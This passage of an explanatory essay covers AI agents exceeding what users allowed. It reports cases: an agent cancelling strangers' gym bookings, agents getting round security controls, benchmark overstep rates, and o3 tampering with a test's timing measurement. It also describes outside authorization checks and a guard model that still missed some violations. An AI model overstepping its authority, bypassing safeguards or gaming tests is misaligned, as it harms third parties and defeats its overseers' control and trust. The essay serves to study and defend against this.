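| It took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| It got round a security control | 1.3% |
| It asked when it should have carried on | 1.2% |

The percentages are shares of reported failures, so they don't mean that agents exceed their scope in 7.5% of tasks. Mittal and colleagues say that Reddit can't be used to estimate how common a failure is. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures those users had encountered most often were not the ones with the most complaints on Reddit.

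Complaints about missing questions were more than three times as common as complaints about needless ones. But a needless question is a small annoyance, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database, so this ratio doesn't show that developers should make agents ask more. The survey's participants also judged the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, so some of the worst oversteps may never appear in any collection of complaints.

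Agents don't always keep to the limits that users state, as the first row of the table shows. Those users had told the agent what to do or avoid, so it had nothing to infer if their instructions were as clear as they thought.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents on how their models should behave. Versions of OpenAI's Model Spec from 2025 told models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and to act within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to read instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". An assistant reads Bird's question too literally if it answers only "yes" or "no", and too liberally if it treats his wish as permission to remove people.

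OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which a model follows the Spec and the applicable instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but the company doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative, so a model shouldn't give itself permission to do something just because it thinks the result would be good. Where it is unclear how the Spec applies, the preamble, which sets out the document's broader aims, should help resolve the question.

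Anthropic relies more on judgment. It wants models to understand the reasons behind its guidance, because fixed rules can produce bad results in unforeseen situations. It accepts that rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and keeps a few absolute ones for especially high-stakes cases. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, to take special care before destructive actions, and to say it can't complete a task rather than bypass a safeguard.

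That last point applies to the gym case. The agent could have told Bird that it could only move him up the list by cancelling other people's places, and that it wouldn't do this. It was running on a Claude model, though the reports don't establish which one or how OpenClaw had instructed it. In the benchmark, models from both companies overstepped in more than 15% of runs, so guidance of this kind is better evidence of what the developers want than of what their models will do.

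### Inferring limits or enforcing them

The case for having the assistant infer limits is that nobody can state them all. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* describes a line that its writer decided to add to every prompt after the gym story. It tells the agent to use only options open to an ordinary user, and not to exploit vulnerabilities, change anyone else's booking or do anything irreversible without asking. The line is good and would have covered Bird's case, but the writer already knew what had gone wrong. It doesn't mention spending money or sharing private information, and an agent still has to judge which options an ordinary user has.

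A list of forbidden actions would probably not have prevented Benning's double-booked dinner in the opening examples, because she wanted the agent to book a table. The agent would have had to connect her request with her calendar to avoid the mistake.

Relying on inference also gives inconsistent results. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times with each combination of model and harness, and in 24.3% of these sets of three runs, the agent overstepped at least once. One safe run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe. An agent that infers limits too eagerly will also refuse to do things the user would have allowed.

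The alternative is to have software outside the model check each action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that this check should happen when the agent calls a tool, such as a command to delete a file. A valid login establishes only who is making the request, so the software also has to confirm that this person is allowed to take this particular action and has delegated it to the agent. The gym's booking system didn't check whether the person was allowed to cancel, so it accepted a cancellation from someone who didn't hold the reservation.

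After the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government agency responsible for cyber security, advised organisations to authenticate the people who use their services and to scan their software for flaws. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, to limit the agents' access, and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions. This is sensible, but approving every step of a gym booking may take as much effort as booking the class oneself.

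An outside check works best when the limit depends on something that software already records. In the drafts example, the folder's software records who owns each file, so it could let the assistant move the user's own drafts to the recycling bin but block changes to a colleague's, however sure the assistant is of reading B. If the colleague had asked the user to clear out those files, the block would be inconvenient, but the colleague could give permission directly.

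The same check can't show whether the user meant A or B, because the user owns drafts that fall under both. Fixed rules can also have gaps, like the one in the approval step that let Benning's agent buy the bikini.

Developers can use a second model to check for limits that no file system records, though this brings back some of the uncertainty of inference. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) trained a small model to watch an agent that operates a phone. Before the agent takes each action, the small model compares that action with the user's request and a running record of what the user has authorised. The record keeps the user's instructions separate from those that only appeared on the screen. For example, if the user wants to send money to a number in a message, the small model may block the transfer as soon as the agent selects a different recipient, and must block it before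 the agent confirms the transfer.

The trained model stopped 76.2% of 210 recorded runs that each ended in a violation, compared with 64.5% for the same model without the training. Training made a bigger difference to how often the model stepped in too early, which fell from 58.6% to 5.2%. In a live test with 110 tasks, the guard reduced the number of fully successful attacks from 13 to 3, and the agent completed more tasks with the guard (58) than without it (48).

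The guard still missed almost a quarter of the recorded violations. On a phone, it took a median of 4.7 seconds to judge an action, adding about a minute and a half to a 20-step task. The researchers also built the violations around attacks, such as false instructions in an advertisement. The gym agent overstepped without an attacker, and the benchmark results suggest that such cases are at least as common as those involving attacks.

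The two approaches work better together than alone. Fixed permissions suit actions that are irreversible or affect other people, where a mistake is serious and the limit is usually easy to state. Within those permissions, the assistant can infer what the user would want and ask when it isn't sure.

### Misreading or disregard

An assistant can overstep because it misunderstood what the user allowed, or it can understand and go ahead anyway. The benchmark's 19.2% includes both cases. More context or a clarifying question can correct a misunderstanding, but will do little if the assistant already understood the limit.

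A developer can investigate this by asking the model separately what the user wanted. The developer gives a fresh copy of the model the same instruction and context, but no task to complete, and asks what the user has allowed. The answers can then be compared with what the model did when it was working:

| What the model says, asked separately | It took the action | It didn't take the action |
|---|---|---|
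| The user allowed this | Probably a misreading, if the user hadn't | Caution or chance |
| The user didn't allow this | Probably disregard | It kept to the limit |

Both the task and the question about what the user allowed need repeating, because a model's actions and answers vary. Suppose an agent cancels someone else's booking in 6 of 20 runs, and copies of the model, asked whether the user had allowed this, say no in 19 of 20 answers. If the agent also misreads the instruction in about 1 of 20 runs, misreading explains about one of the six cancellations.

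The developer should begin with an open question, such as "What may the assistant do here, and what may it not do?", because "Did the user allow you to cancel a stranger's booking?" suggests the answer. Timing also matters. The gym agent told Bird that it should have been more careful, but only after he asked it to undo the removal. By then he had made his displeasure clear, so the apology is poor evidence of what the agent understood beforehand.

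A model that "disregards" a limit may be able to state it when asked but fail to apply it while working on another task, without having decided to ignore it. People do this too, like the participants who reached for the hidden candle although they knew the director couldn't see it.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported a clear case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster, and it tampered with how the test measured the result. When METR asked whether the user had intended this, o3 answered no ten times out of ten, so misreading is an unlikely explanation. METR also found that telling the model to solve tasks in the intended way didn't reliably stop this behaviour, as one would expect if it had not misread the task. The model is now old, and it gave these answers after the event, so they share some of the weakness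 of the gym agent's apology.

A developer can check for that weakness by asking the same question about runs in which the model solved the task honestly. If the model disowns those solutions too, it is probably just reacting to a question that sounds like an accusation.
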